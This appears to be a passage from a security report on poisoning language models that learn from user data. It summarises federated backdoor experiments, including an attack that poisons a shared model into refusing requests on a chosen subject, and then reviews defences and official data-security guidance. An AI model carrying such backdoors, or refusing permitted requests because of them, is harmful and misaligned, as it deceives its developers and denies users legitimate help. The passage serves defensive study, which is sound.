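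Experiments on federated language models are still small, and their results are mixed. When Zhao and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the data of one participant out of ten, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time. With four affected participants, it worked more than 60% of the time. Two defences that look for unusual updates kept the success rate close to zero while the affected participants were a minority, but failed once they were the majority. These results partly agree with those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, since a few bad participants achieved little. They also show that text that spreads through honest users is dangerous, because it can reach most of the participants without the attacker controlling any of them. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested another attack with a narrow aim, in which between 1% and 20% of participants trained a shared language model to refuse requests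 on a chosen subject.

Ten participants are a poor model of a service with millions of users. Most chatbot developers also collect conversations centrally, so they have no separate update from each user for these defences to compare. Unlike a federated server, however, they can check the text before training. Some federated defences also depend on trusted data. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) gives the server a clean set equal to 1% to 4% of all the training data for a final round of training. For a developer that trains on 10 million conversations, that would be at least 100,000 vetted ones.

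### Official guidance

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI wrote the most directly relevant official advice, *AI Data Security* (2025), with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its intended readers include defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). These organisations can often choose their data suppliers, whereas the operator of a public chatbot that learns from its users has less control over who supplies its data.

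The agencies recommend using data only from authoritative sources where possible. They also recommend logging the origin and history of each piece of data in a signed database where people can add entries but can't secretly change old ones. Anyone who revises a data set, including one used for preference tuning, should sign the revision digitally. Organisations that buy data or models should consider requiring the supplier to certify that these contain no data known to be compromised.

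A digital signature proves who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. It can't prove that the content is true, so a contractor can still sign a false rating. Signatures are therefore most useful against insiders and thieves who alter stored data, and for finding everything a contributor sent after that contributor is caught. With anonymous users, the service can sign each record on arrival, which reveals later tampering but doesn't show who sent the record.

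The most demanding recommendation for continual learning is to verify and validate the system each time new data or user feedback enters the model, and to handle that feedback as securely as any other training data. A developer that updates its model once a year can have experts do the checks, but one that updates every five hours would have to rely mostly on automated tests.

Taken literally, the agencies' preference for authoritative sources would rule out learning from unvetted users. The NIST taxonomy suggests a less drastic approach. It distinguishes attackers by what they control, and a developer could likewise decide how much control each group of users gets. The developer might let staff write answers, let business customers correct answers in a model that only they use, let registered users rate replies within a yearly limit, and use anonymous conversations only to find questions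 that the model answers badly.
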